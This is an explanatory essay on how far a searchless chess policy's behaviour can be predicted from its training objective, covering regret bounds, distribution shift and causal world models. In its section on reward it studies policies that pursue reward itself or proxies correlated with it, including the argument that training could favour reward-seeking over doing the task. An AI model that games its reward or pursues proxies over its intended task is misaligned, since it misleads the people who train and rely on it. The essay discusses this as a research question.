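# Predicting learned policies without search from their training objective

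## Predicting a player from what it was built to do

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for every available action, in each situation. A chess program is a policy because it takes a position and returns a move. Programmers build chess policies in two ways. A search player, such as the engine Stockfish, compares possible continuations and picks the move whose continuations score best. A searchless policy is a neural network fitted beforehand to good play. It chooses a move in a single pass of arithmetic, or by scoring each legal move once, without building a tree of future moves. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, calls search players direct optimisers and searchless policies amortised optimisers. Both kinds can be strong. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, put searchless chess networks at up to human master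 strength.

Observers usually predict a search player by its purpose. Someone who has no idea what move Stockfish will play next can still expect it to win, because the program ranks moves by how well they turn out. It is much less clear that this approach works for a policy without search. Its makers chose a training objective, a quantity that training pushed up or down, but when the trained network plays, it doesn't check its moves against that quantity. How much of the network's behaviour can an observer predict from the objective, and do those predictions hold in situations unlike those of training?

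### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The fullest statement of the shortcut is *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a mid-2010s wiki on mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its move in every position. But they knew how the program chose moves, and from that they could predict that its games would tend to end in wins. Vingean uncertainty is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once submitted a story about a greater-than-human mind and got it back with the remark that nobody could write it.

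In a thought experiment on Arbital, an observer can forecast the result of a chess game without deriving it from forecasts of the moves. At every turn, the observer writes down a probability for each of Deep Blue's legal moves. Another player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from exactly these probabilities. The observer has the same move-by-move forecast for both players but expects to lose only to Deep Blue, since RandomBlue will sooner or later draw a blunder. If RandomBlue makes a move that the observer thought very unlikely, it is probably a bad one. But if Deep Blue makes that move, the observer should expect a worse game than before, because the program has estimated a better chance of winning from it than from every alternative. The observer needs to reason this way only because its computing power is limited. With enough computing power, it could play out every line.

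*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates what the observer has to know with the example of being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but can predict the arrival, provided that the driver wants to get to the airport, plans well enough, and knows the city. Yudkowsky remarks that the driver's knowledge of the city is a relation between driver and city, and hence a property of both. This condition is easy to overlook with a search player, which can apply the rules of chess in any legal position, but it is the condition most open to doubt with a trained network, because what the network has learned depends on which positions its training data contained.

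One commenter on the essay objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, without any intelligence involved. A reply in the thread seems right to distinguish the two cases. The probabilities for each bounce are enough to work out where the ball ends up, but working out that Kasparov wins takes more than the probabilities for each of his moves.

Another commenter used a thermostat to argue that nothing here is mysterious. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, since this depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the room will be at 20°C. The example is relevant to searchless policies because a thermostat does no search. It applies a fixed rule from a reading to an action, and an observer can still predict the result from what it was built to do. Prediction from purpose therefore works without search at decision time, as long as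 the rule suits the conditions. If the heater is too weak for a hard frost, the room will not be at 20°C.

### Efficient relative to whom

Arbital's term for a player good enough to support the forecast is "efficient". Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict in advance. For actions, this means the agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of.

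Suppose someone expects the player to choose X, but the observer can see that Y would achieve more of the player's goal. If the player is efficient relative to the observer, it will not choose X unless the observer has missed a flaw in Y or a merit in X.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts a chess engine of 1985 with one of 2015. The 1985 engine might lose to a moderately strong amateur, and a human could find quirks that helped to predict it, such as moving its queen more often than winning required. An unaided human can't detect any such departure from good play in the 2015 engine. When it pushes a pawn, the human's only explanation is that the push had a good chance of leading to a win.

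The 2015 engine may still have quirks that this human can no longer detect. The same program can be efficient relative to a club player but inefficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to think, or to anyone who owns a stronger program. Arbital's pages are not consistent on whether modern engines are efficient relative to grandmasters. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* says that an odd-looking move by a modern engine need not be secretly clever. *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* puts computer chess at roughly the efficient level by 2016, because teams of a human and a machine had begun to lose to machines alone, but it marks this claim as needing a citation.

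Playing strength also doesn't establish that a program can be predicted from what it was built to do. A program can beat every human at a rich game, with moves that shock the masters, and still have odd weak spots where a master can see that its move is wrong. Arbital would call such a program strongly superhuman but not efficient. If the weak spots come up rarely, they will barely affect its results.

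Efficiency is a strong assumption. A commenter on the definition page objected that few arguments about advanced AI need it, because the systems under discussion are usually better than humans in only some respects. The reply was that people do often assume efficiency where something weaker would be enough. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* drew a similar complaint, that many of the hard cases lie at intermediate levels of ability. Chess networks are one such case. An observer may well be able to rely on the inference from Y to "not X" in ordinary positions but not in unusual ones.

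The definition doesn't mention search, so a searchless policy could in principle be efficient too, but the observer has different evidence for it. To predict a search player, the observer can use its track record and its program text, which contains a step that selects an action because of the action's estimated consequences, whereas the evidence for a searchless policy is its track record and training history, both of which concern the positions that happened to come up.

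### One position, with search and without

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a position in which White's only winning move is knight to g6, which sacrifices the knight. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 with checkmate.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that uses search to choose its moves and that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position s and outputs (p, v) = f(s). The policy output p gives a probability for each move, and the value output v estimates the game's outcome, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Many writers speak of a policy network and a value network, whether or not the two share their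 weights.

The search then runs many simulations. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a later paper on AlphaZero, describes one simulation as a walk from the root of the tree (the current position) to a leaf (a position that the network has yet to evaluate). With invented figures, the search goes like this:

1. The network evaluates the root. It gives a quiet rook move a probability of 0.60 and the knight move 0.05.
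2. The program walks down the tree. In each position it picks the move with the highest sum Q(s,a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)), where Q is the move's average value so far, the N's count visits, and c is a constant. This is the usual form of a rule called PUCT. It favours moves with good results and high probability, and it gives neglected moves their turn.
3. At the leaf the network produces a new v, and the program adds it to the averages of all moves on the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.
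4. When the simulations are over, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The quiet move averages +0.1 and takes most of the early visits. The knight move's first visit returns −0.2, because a pawn can take White's knight, and its second, after the capture, returns −0.3. The third visit reaches the mate and returns +1. This raises the average to about +0.17, which is better than the quiet move. Nearly every further visit also returns +1, so the search increasingly favors the knight move despite the network's first estimate. AlphaZero and Stockfish are both search players in the sense used here, but Stockfish uses a different method called alpha-beta, which discards branches that another line provably beats. In 2017, Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand.

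A searchless policy has to do without steps 2 and 3. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on Stockfish's judgements of positions from 10 million human games, and built three such policies:

- Copying the best move. The network gives every move a probability of being Stockfish's choice, and the policy plays argmax P(a|s), the move with the highest probability.
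- Scoring each legal move. The network estimates the win percentage Q̂(s,a) for every legal move, and the policy plays argmax Q̂(s,a).
- Scoring each successor position. The program applies each legal move to get the position T(s,a), in which the opponent is to move. The policy plays argmin V̂(T(s,a)), the move that leaves the opponent worst off.

In the example, all three policies must prefer the knight sacrifice without playing out the capture and the mate. Each will do so only if training has left enough information in its weights to rate the sacrifice correctly.

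The line between the two kinds of player is blurred in two cases. The first is a policy that scores thirty legal moves and takes the maximum. It compares actions when it moves, so it optimises the network's estimate, but it looks no further than the move itself or the position right after it and is commonly counted as searchless. The second is a policy with a fixed, shallow decoding procedure, which Miłosz and colleagues also count as searchless.

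The line between search and no search is also blurred inside the network. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type, on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. They overwrote the network's internal activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. In a middle layer, overwriting the square of the player's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most sensitive unrelated square lowered them by 0.55. A simple probe also predicted the second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and about more than one line of play. Jenner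 and colleagues picked puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and they do not claim that the network uses it everywhere. Still, "searchless" is best understood as a description of the program around the network, which leaves open what the network computes in its single pass.

### Regret, and how far an objective fixes a move

A network learns from a training distribution, which is a set of situations together with their frequencies. A situation is out of distribution if it is absent from that set or very rare in it. A new position need not be out of distribution in any interesting sense. In the test games of Ruoss and colleagues, only 14.7% of the boards also occurred in the training data, mostly early in the game, but the other boards came from the same sort of human play. A subtler shift occurs when a network trains on games between search players and then plays by itself. Miłosz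 and colleagues point out that the network's own weaker moves lead it into positions that the search players seldom reached.

A measure of how well a policy does in a position is its regret. Let Q∗(s,a) be the value of playing action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards, and let V∗(s) be the value of the best action, V∗(s) = max Q∗(s,a). Then

regret of a in s = V∗(s) − Q∗(s,a).

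A policy is near-optimal for a stated objective and set of situations if its regret is small. With perfect play, a chess position has only three possible values (win, draw and loss), so in practice researchers have to use an engine's estimated win percentage in place of Q∗. Ruoss and colleagues calculate this percentage from Stockfish's score with a standard formula, which gives about 59% for a one-pawn advantage.

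Suppose an observer knows only that the policy's regret in s is at most ε. Then the policy must choose an action with V∗(s) − Q∗(s,a) ≤ ε, but the objective doesn't narrow the choice further. In the knight position, the best move is worth 100%. If the next best is worth 60%, every policy with a regret below 40 points plays the knight to g6, so the observer can predict the move without knowing anything else about the policy. In an opening position with ten moves worth between 50% and 52%, a policy with a regret of up to 2 points may play any of the ten. To predict which one, the observer would need to know about the training data, such as which openings were popular in it.

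A bound on average regret is much weaker. A policy whose regret averages 1 point over the training distribution can still lose 40 points in one position out of 40 if it plays perfectly in the others. The average gives no bound for positions outside the distribution.

### Three things to predict

The argument about Deep Blue concerned predicting the result of a game. Predicting the player's next move is a separate problem, as the ten openings show, and so is predicting the kind of mistake it will make. An observer can be well placed to predict one of these but not the others.

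For results the standard instrument is the Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, with a draw counted as half a point, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. *Superhuman isn't well specified* lists rough ratings of 2837 for the best human player and 3700 for the best engines. At those ratings, the human could expect about seven points in a thousand games. But the formula holds within one pool of players who play each other, and humans mostly don't play engines. Ruoss and colleagues found that one network's ratings in two pools differed by nearly 600 points. A rating also summarizes only results, so players with the same rating can choose quite different moves and lose for different reasons.

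We can predict a policy's move from its training objective when few moves are within the policy's regret of the best move. These predictions are most precise in tactical positions, where a mistake also does the most damage.

If a player is efficient relative to an observer, the observer by definition cannot predict its mistakes. If it is not, knowing that it aims to win still helps little in predicting them, because a mistake is a departure from that aim. Details of its training and design help more. For example, Ruoss and colleagues' networks receive the current board but not the history of the game, so anyone who knows this can predict that the networks will have trouble with the rule that a threefold repetition is a draw.

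Research on networks' internals may add to such predictions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) attributes some of Leela's failures on puzzles to learned priors that override its look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues cite a study in which the final layer often replaced a winning move with a safer one, and their own network ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. An observer could therefore expect many failures to be near misses, and perhaps a bias toward caution, neither of which follows from the fact that a network was trained to play well.

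### Three things called the objective

"Objective" can mean the loss on the labels, which is what supervised training reduces; the reward, which in chess is the outcome of the game; or what the designers wanted. Predictions go wrong when people confuse these meanings.

AlphaZero's training loss has the first two side by side:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the outcome of the game (−1, 0 or +1), and π is the share of visits that each move received in the search. The last term discourages large weights. The value output v learns to predict z, and the policy output p learns to match π. No term rewards p for winning when it plays without search. Miłosz and colleagues regard the visit shares as only a noisy guide to the move a searchless player should make, so they trained their network further on the results of its own searchless games. A version they trained on puzzles alone made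 the study's largest gains in tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo points.

Even when the labels are Stockfish's best moves, a low loss is not the same as a low regret. The copying policy of Ruoss and colleagues is trained with a loss of −log P(a|s) on the labelled move. Suppose it gives that move a probability of 0.4 and another move 0.6. It will play the other move, and its loss will be 0.92 (in natural logarithms) whether that move is almost as good or loses the queen. The policy that scores every legal move also has labels for the inferior moves, so its training distinguishes a slight inaccuracy from a blunder.

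Ruoss and colleagues wanted to find out whether a network could approximate a search algorithm, and they say that building a state-of-the-art engine was not their goal. They did want their policy to win from winning positions, but it sometimes failed to. The labels gave every forced mate the same value, 100%, however many moves it took. Training therefore gave the network no preference for a mate in three over a mate in five, and it might switch to yet another plan on the next move. Some won games ended in draws or even losses this way, although each move was as good as any other by the labels. To address this, they used search again, letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

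## What theory guarantees about a trained policy, and where the guarantee ends

Ruoss and colleagues' network failed to finish some games it was winning. Stockfish could finish them because it searched for the mate from the position on the board, whereas the network had to rely on weights fitted earlier to other positions. Both methods are meant to find the best action in a given situation, and most of what theory can guarantee about a searchless policy follows from this difference in how they do it.

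### Solving each case, or fitting all of them at once

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets out the two procedures in general form. He works with costs to minimise, but the same thing can be written with values to maximise. Search solves a new problem in every situation s:

a∗(s) = argmax_a Q(s,a).

Amortised training solves one problem, in which the unknowns are the network's weights θ:

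θ∗ = argmax_θ E_{s∼p} [ Q(s, π_θ(s)) ].

Here π_θ is the policy with weights θ, p is the training distribution, and E is the average over it. After training, the program plays π_θ∗(s) and no longer computes Q. Training amortises the computation, meaning that the work of one long optimisation is spread over all the situations in which the policy later acts. For a simulated humanoid robot that needs 17 joint torques at every step, Amos found that a learned policy was about 1,000 times faster than a numerical optimiser that started from scratch each time.

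A common variant is to compute the solutions a∗(s) first, then train the network to reduce the distance between its outputs and these solutions. In control and reinforcement learning, this is called behavioural cloning. Amos warns that it can fail when a situation has several good solutions. For example, if a robot can pass a pillar on the left or right, the output with the smallest average squared distance from both solutions steers it into the pillar.

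Amos writes that amortised methods work best when the range of situations is not too wide, and that they often generalise poorly. When a program can check a proposed solution quickly, for instance by substituting it into the equation it should solve, it can pass the bad ones to an ordinary solver. Chess has no such check for most moves. Finding out whether a quiet rook move is the best one available requires the search that the policy was meant to replace.

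Search has a similar weakness if Q is learned. Amos points out that an optimiser applied to a learned value estimate may find actions with high estimated values that work badly on the real system. The two procedures therefore differ most clearly in a game like chess, where a program with enough time can follow every line to a result defined by the rules.

### The limit of unlimited compute

Millidge first wrote the distinction between "direct" and "amortised" optimisation in the notation of variational inference, a statistical method that fits the parameters of a probability distribution. A commenter objected that this notation did not match Millidge's own examples. Tree search picks an action and updates no parameters, so its natural formula is an optimum over actions. For amortised training, the natural formula is an optimum over weights of an objective averaged over a dataset. Others noticed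 that Millidge had maximised a loss he meant to minimise. The corrected version is essentially the pair of formulas above.

His most useful claim is that, with unlimited compute, a direct optimiser finds the optimal solution, while an amortised optimiser finds the best possible fit to its data, which may be something else. In chess, a search player with unlimited compute would play perfectly, whereas a network trained with unlimited compute on club players' moves would learn exactly how likely those players are to make each move, including their typical blunders. If the network always played the most probable move, it would play better than the average club player, because many blunders are individual lapses, but it would still make the mistakes that most club players share. Training on labels from Stockfish raises the limit considerably, though the limit is still Stockfish's evaluation after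 a limited search time.

The claim assumes that the dataset stays fixed. One commenter pointed out that in reinforcement learning, extra compute mostly goes into gathering more experience. An agent with unlimited experience of every situation would learn what a direct optimiser would have computed, including any solutions that its designers did not want. This is right, but a program that learns from its own games may not encounter every situation.

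"Best fit" also doesn't determine what a policy does where the data contain no examples, because policies that differ only there fit the data equally well. Millidge refers to the Bayesian posterior, which combines the data with a prior, the assumptions held before seeing any data. Far from the data, the posterior depends mostly on the prior. For a neural network, the prior is whatever tendencies its architecture and training method have, and no one has a usable description of what those tendencies imply for strange chess positions.

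### How far a good average reaches

Suppose that training has gone well and the policy's average regret is small. What does this imply for a new set of situations? Let p(s) be the frequency of situation s in training, q(s) its frequency in use, and r(s) the policy's regret in it. Then

average regret in use = Σ q(s) r(s) = Σ [q(s)/p(s)] · p(s) r(s) ≤ C · Σ p(s) r(s),

where C is the largest value of q(s)/p(s). The last sum is the average training regret. The inequality holds because regret is never negative, so putting the largest ratio in place of every other ratio can only raise the total.

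If endgames make up 1% of the positions in training and 20% of those in use, and every other kind of position is rarer in use than in training, C is 20. A policy with an average regret of 0.5 points of win probability in training then has an average regret of at most 10 points in use. A policy could reach that limit by losing 50 points in every endgame and none elsewhere, which averages to 0.5 points in training and 10 in use.

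If a situation that occurs in use has a training frequency of zero, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Any guarantee would then need further assumptions, because changing a policy's move in that situation to the worst legal move leaves its average training regret the same. A proof based only on that average therefore cannot distinguish the original policy from the altered one.

Very rare situations are almost as bad. If a policy fails completely, losing 100 points, on a type of position that it met once in a million training positions, the failure adds only 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 points to the training average. Nobody would notice it in a training curve or a rating. But an opponent who can steer every game into such positions makes C equal to a million, and the bound rises to 100 points, which is exactly what the policy loses there. With random testing, a tester would need about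 3 million independent positions without a failure to be 95% confident that failures are rarer than one in a million.

Most boards in an ordinary game are absent from the stored training data, as Ruoss and colleagues' test games showed. If the training frequency p described that dataset, it would be zero for these boards. The bound is useful only if p describes the process that produced the dataset, in this case human play, from which a tester can draw fresh games to measure the average regret. Machine-learning researchers normally call the step from the stored positions to this wider process generalisation, and they can measure it with held-out data. Held-out human games don't measure the further step from human play to some other source of positions.

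Sorting positions into kinds, such as rook endgames, and comparing how often each kind occurs can avoid zero frequencies, but this works only if the policy's regret within each kind stays about the same. Within the single category of rook endgames, a policy may play well in positions that people reach and badly in those that a puzzle composer invents.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar positions

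A policy also affects which positions it will have to play. To see how this matters, treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, so that V∗(s) is the chance of winning from s with the best possible play against this opponent. Let the policy start at s₁ and make T moves. Then

V∗(s₁) − (the policy's chance of winning from s₁) = E Σ_t [ V∗(s_t) − Q∗(s_t, a_t) ],

where the sum runs over the policy's T moves, and the average is over games that the policy itself plays. Each term on the right is the regret of one move. The proof is short. Q∗(s_t, a_t) is the average of V∗(s_{t+1}) over the opponent's possible replies. When the terms are added up, each position's value therefore appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the value at the start and the result at the end are left.

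This is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced to reinforcement learning in 2002. The result is exact, so a policy that starts with a 50% chance and loses half a percentage point per move over 40 moves ends with a 30% chance. But the regrets must come from positions that the policy itself reaches, and its training average usually comes from other players' games.

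Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can cost a policy that copies an expert. Take a task of T steps in which every mistake costs 1, and suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits. After its first mistake it may be in a situation that the expert never got into. Training has taught it nothing about how to recover, so in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t then costs up to T − t + 1. Each step has a chance of at most ε of being the first mistake, so the expected cost is at most

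ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 5 mistakes per run, whereas an error rate that stayed at one in a thousand would give 0.1. A standard illustration is a car trained on recordings of careful drivers. The recordings contain hardly any examples of a car drifting towards the edge of the road, so once the trained car drifts, it has little to go on.

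Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the policy act, having the expert label the situations it reaches, adding them to the data, and training again, repeating this several times. If the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches is then ε, the lemma gives a total loss on the order of Tε, provided that an expert who took over after a mistake could limit the damage. The method needs an expert who can label any situation the policy reaches, which is hard to arrange with human drivers but easy in chess, where Stockfish can evaluate any legal position.

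The T² factor doesn't carry over to chess directly, because a player can lose a game only once. But a small inaccuracy can still lead to a lost game, even in a short one. Suppose a policy in a won position has a 1% chance of departing from perfect play on each of 40 moves, and each departure loses only 2 points if the policy plays well afterwards. The chance of at least one departure is about 33%. If the policy always loses from the positions that follow, it can lose up to about 33 points on average. If it has learned to play those positions as well as the others, it loses at most 40 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.8 points on average.

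Real chess networks fall between these two cases. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on positions from human games, which are full of mistakes, so the training data shows how play continues after many of them. Miłosz and colleagues trained their network further on searchless games, which also exposed it to positions that its own inaccuracies produce.

### Can anyone characterise unfamiliar behaviour in advance?

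Millidge expects more predictability than these bounds guarantee. He argues that, at least in theory, one can characterise precisely how an amortised agent will behave out of distribution before deployment, and that it will probably stay close to its previous behaviour. This is because amortised training is a form of statistical modelling, he argues, and such models follow scaling laws, which are regular curves along which error falls as the network, the data or the amount of computation grows. He contrasts this with a direct optimiser, which can arrive at entirely new behaviour just by searching for longer.

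A commenter asked why a curve measured in distribution should predict anything out of distribution. The commenter thought that more scale would presumably reduce errors there too, but that it is hard to say by how much because nobody can list all the possible unfamiliar datasets. Another writer, who explained and endorsed Millidge's distinction, concluded that an amortised policy may look like a direct optimiser on its training distribution but diverge arbitrarily far from one elsewhere.

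The frequency-ratio bound supports the objection. Suppose bigger networks reduce the average regret from 1 point to 0.1. For positions that occur once in a million, the bound falls from 1,000,000 points to 100,000, but a policy can lose at most 100. To guarantee a regret of at most 10 points on these positions, the average would have to fall to 0.00001. If every tenfold increase in compute halved the average regret (an invented rate, but scaling laws have this shape), reducing it from 1 point to 0.00001 would take about 17 tenfold increases.

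A policy can still play well when the bound is empty. Networks often act sensibly in situations that no theorem covers, and Millidge may well be right that they mostly stay near their earlier behaviour. But this is an observation about the networks people have trained so far, and it doesn't follow from their being amortised.

A narrower version of his claim is easier to defend. A researcher can measure the regret of small networks on a specific kind of unfamiliar position and extrapolate to a larger network. This may work, but only for kinds of positions that someone has thought of. Searchless policies are also practical to test directly, without scaling laws, because a frozen network answers in one pass and gives the same probabilities each time. A tester can therefore try a very large number of chosen positions before relying on the network.

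The contrast with direct optimisers is less secure than the two formulas suggest. Millidge thinks it is hard for current networks to carry out powerful search in a single pass, because they have a fixed number of layers and no branching, but he allows that training might produce some search inside the network. Several commenters thought he was too confident about what an internal optimiser would require. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network represents its own later moves, which is some evidence for the commenters' view. This is far from the unbounded search Millidge had in mind, but it means that knowing how a policy was trained isn't enough to determine how it will generalise.

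### What reward does to a policy

All of these bounds concern how much a policy loses. Whether a policy trained by reward in some sense aims at reward is a separate question. If such a policy did aim at reward, an observer could predict its behavior in new situations the way one predicts Deep Blue.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of such policies. He was writing about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and have no model of the environment. The simplest update of this kind, known as REINFORCE, is

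θ ← θ + α · R · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s),

where a is the action that the policy took, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small step size. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. R controls the size and direction of a change in the weights, and when training stops it drops out of the calculation altogether. Turner concludes that one should think of reward as something that shapes a policy's habits. Whether the policy also comes to pursue reward is then an open question, which the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't answer.

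Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. If an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours reward. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that care about this above all else. Some theorems show that reinforcement learning converges to a policy that is optimal for the reward, but they assume that the learner tries everything often enough, and a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

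The example of the red object makes the same point as the frequency-ratio bound. Two policies that behave identically throughout training have the same training regret, but they can behave quite differently when the goal is blue. Turner's argument doesn't undermine predictions within the training distribution, where a low-regret policy gets close to the best possible reward whatever it is aiming at.

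One commenter on Turner's essay objected that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would do better in training by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent would tend to favour the first strategy. The commenter added that incomplete exploration wouldn't prevent this unless reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. This seems a good objection wherever the two differ during training, but if they never differ, training gives no reason to prefer either strategy.

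Another objection is that a model-free method can produce a policy that does track reward. It appears in the forum thread *when is reward ever the optimization target*, where the opening question credits the writer Gwern with the view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An answer in the thread describes a machine with two levers, where only the left lever gives a reward. A simple network without inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the levers are then swapped, it keeps pulling left because its policy is a fixed habit. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, and this one receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen. The same training method, which has no model of the levers, is used for both networks, but the recurrent network learns a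 policy that responds to reward.

The example shows that a trained policy can pursue reward even if the training algorithm does not plan for it. It is less clear that the example helps predict behaviour out of distribution. Tracking rewards is useful to the recurrent network in training only if swaps happen there, so its flexible behaviour is a response to a familiar kind of change. According to the same answer, a one-line rule could replace the recurrent network by keeping the last lever if recent rewards are high enough and switching otherwise. An observer who sees the policy switch levers can't tell whether it is reasoning about reward or following such a rule.

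Other critics thought Turner was attacking a mistake that few specialists made. One suggested distinguishing the target of the reinforcement-learning algorithm, which does look for policies with high reward, from the target of the policy it produces. This distinction removes much of the disagreement. Turner later withdrew part of his case. He had assumed that a system has no concept of reward early in training, so training could not reinforce thoughts about it. But language models already have the concept from their training text, and he now considers policies that pursue reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect them to arise spontaneously.

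The difference between pursuing reward and trying to win matters little in practice for a chess policy. The reward is the result on the board, so the two differ only if someone interferes with the scorekeeping. The warning about things that accompany reward still applies. If keeping the king safe goes with winning in nearly all training positions, a policy may have learned to keep the king safe even in a position where that loses.

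### What robust performance requires

Another approach is to assume that a policy does well across many conditions and work out what the policy must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known utility, in an environment where variables affect one another. Interventions can change the environment by setting a variable to a fixed value or altering it in some regular way. The agent is told what has changed and must decide well without retraining.

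They prove that for almost all such problems, anyone who knows the agent's optimal decisions under every mixture of these interventions can reconstruct the causal structure behind the utility, meaning which variables affect which and with what probabilities. For example, suppose an umbrella is worth 4 to the agent on a rainy day and −1 on a dry one, and the observer doesn't know the chance of rain, w. The expected gain from taking the umbrella is 4w − (1 − w) = 5w − 1. Now the observer announces that, with probability m, some outside force will keep the day dry. The expected gain falls to (1 − m)(5w − 1) − m, and an optimal agent leaves the umbrella at home once this is below zero. If the agent changes its decision at m = 0.5, the expected gain is zero there, so 5w − 1 = 1 and the chance of rain must be 0.4. The proof uses the same method, finding the mixture at which the best decision changes,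 and applies it to all the variables that influence the utility.

The observer can recover an approximate causal model even if the agent's decisions are imperfect. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every intervention, the model's error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, though the model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, a causal model with a small error is enough to work out decisions with a small regret.

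Richens and Everitt argue that training on many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn one. Training can't succeed if the data don't determine the model. For example, two variables X and Y may be correlated because X causes Y or because Y causes X, and in general even unlimited samples of the pair from a single, undisturbed source leave both possibilities open. An agent with only these samples has no guarantee of deciding well after an intervention, however large its network is. For policies trained on one distribution, the theorem is therefore closer to an impossibility result.

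The theorem also covers less than its title suggests. It requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, and it applies only when the agent's decision does not change any part of the environment that affects the utility. Diagnosis from a fixed set of symptoms meets the second condition, but chess does not. Richens and Everitt expected that this condition could be removed. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends the theorem to decisions that affect the utility through the environment.

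Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that act over many steps. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent sees the whole state of the environment and receives a goal. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The authors show how to compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with

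|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, an agent that handles goals of depth 101 with δ = 0.1 reveals P to within about 0.07. An agent that handles goals of depth 1,001 with δ = 0.9 reveals P about as precisely, even though it may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. Long tasks require so much knowledge of the environment that even a modest success rate is evidence of that knowledge.

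The method relies on goals that offer a choice. Roughly, the observer asks the agent to try an action 100 times and to commit to getting a certain outcome either at most k times or more than k times. If the outcome has a probability of 0.3, a competent agent prefers "more than k" when k is well below 30 and "at most k" when k is well above it. The value of k at which its preference switches gives an estimate of the probability. The result doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it was trained, so it also covers policies that don't search.

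Richens and colleagues also prove that the requirement of several steps is necessary. An agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach with its next action even though its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. Good performance on one-step tasks is therefore no evidence that a policy contains a model of its environment.

In one experiment, agents learned from records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, which violates the theorem's assumption and makes its bound useless. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. So a low average regret over goals may be enough to recover these probabilities in practice, at least in an environment this small.

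The error bound can be too loose to predict how a policy handles rare events. If an event has a true probability of 0.001 and an agent handles goals of depth 1,001 with δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore satisfy the assumption and still act as if the event never happens. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent that is imperfect or has a limited horizon need not learn unlikely transitions. They stress that they prove only that an observer could extract a model from the policy, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their proof assumes that the agent observes everything and acts deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses cases where these assumptions don't hold.

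Neither theorem applies directly to a network trained only to win at chess. Because it has one goal and the rules never change, the theorems don't imply that it contains a model that would work for other goals or altered rules.

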